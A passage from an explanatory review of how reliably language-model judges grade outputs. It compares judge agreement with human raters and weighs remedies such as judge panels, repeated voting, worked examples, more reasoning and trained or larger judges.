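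Li and colleagues' review describes the 0.78 as the result for unaltered concepts, but that figure covers all 1,786 concepts, both altered and unaltered. The altered concepts probably raised it, because they made the labels more balanced.

The judge did worst on additions, which are closest to what a faithfulness check looks for. The people identified 109 mentions of things that weren't in the profile, mostly common medicines and minor symptoms, while the judge identified 76. Its F1 score on these was 0.58, against 0.75 between the two people. An added medicine is easy to overlook if many patients take it.

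### Which remedies helped

Pooling several judges helps when they make different mistakes. *GPBam* (2026) describes an earlier study of German law exams in which combining three models raised weighted kappa with the experts' marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. The judges needed the full grading context to reach that gain, which was smaller in other conditions. Li and colleagues note that panels were among the judges with the highest agreement in their review. One panel reached 90% and another 96%, against a median of 83%. But the panels and the single judges worked on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that pooling caused the difference.

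A panel can't correct an error that most of its members share. All four judges of medical uncertainty were too lenient by the stricter clinician's standard, and *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* concludes that adding judges did not make the results more valid. In the RAGTruth tests described earlier, a majority vote of three judges improved accuracy on summaries but reduced it on answers to questions.

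Running one judge several times mostly identifies verdicts that vary between runs. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a judge voted three times on whether a predicted edit request would have the same effect as the user's real one. Across 100 pairs, a person agreed with 95% of the unanimous verdicts and two of the four split ones. Sending split verdicts to a person makes sense, but it would have caught only two of the judge's seven disagreements with the person, because the other five were on unanimous verdicts.

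Giving judges worked examples has produced both the largest gain and the largest apparent loss. Showing one judge labelled summaries of the same article raised its balanced accuracy on FaithBench from 68.8% to 84.0%. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated reasoning steps as correct or incorrect, and adding retrieved examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy from 76.6% to 55.0%.

The *LUCID* result is less alarming than it sounds because the judge was already useless without the examples. Of the steps it checked, 91.2% were correct, so a judge that called every step correct would have been right 91.2% of the time. Without the examples, the judge called 82.5% of the steps correct, and random labelling at that rate would be right about 77% of the time. With the examples, it called 56.5% correct, and random labelling at that rate would be right about 55% of the time. The examples made the judge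 stricter without helping it tell good steps from bad ones.

More reasoning before the verdict had little effect in Kochelka and colleagues' test. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its weighted kappa from 0.700 to 0.744 on the 540 texts, but on the 108 new ones kappa fell from 0.750 to 0.739. The low setting may already allow enough reasoning for short texts, so the test doesn't show how much worse a judge would do with no reasoning.

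Training a judge or using a larger one also helps, within limits. Muller and colleagues trained Llama 3 on GPT-4's written evaluations, and it did considerably better on their tests. Narayanan found a gap between how often a judge agreed with experts and how often it agreed with crowd workers, and a judge 64 times larger did not close it.
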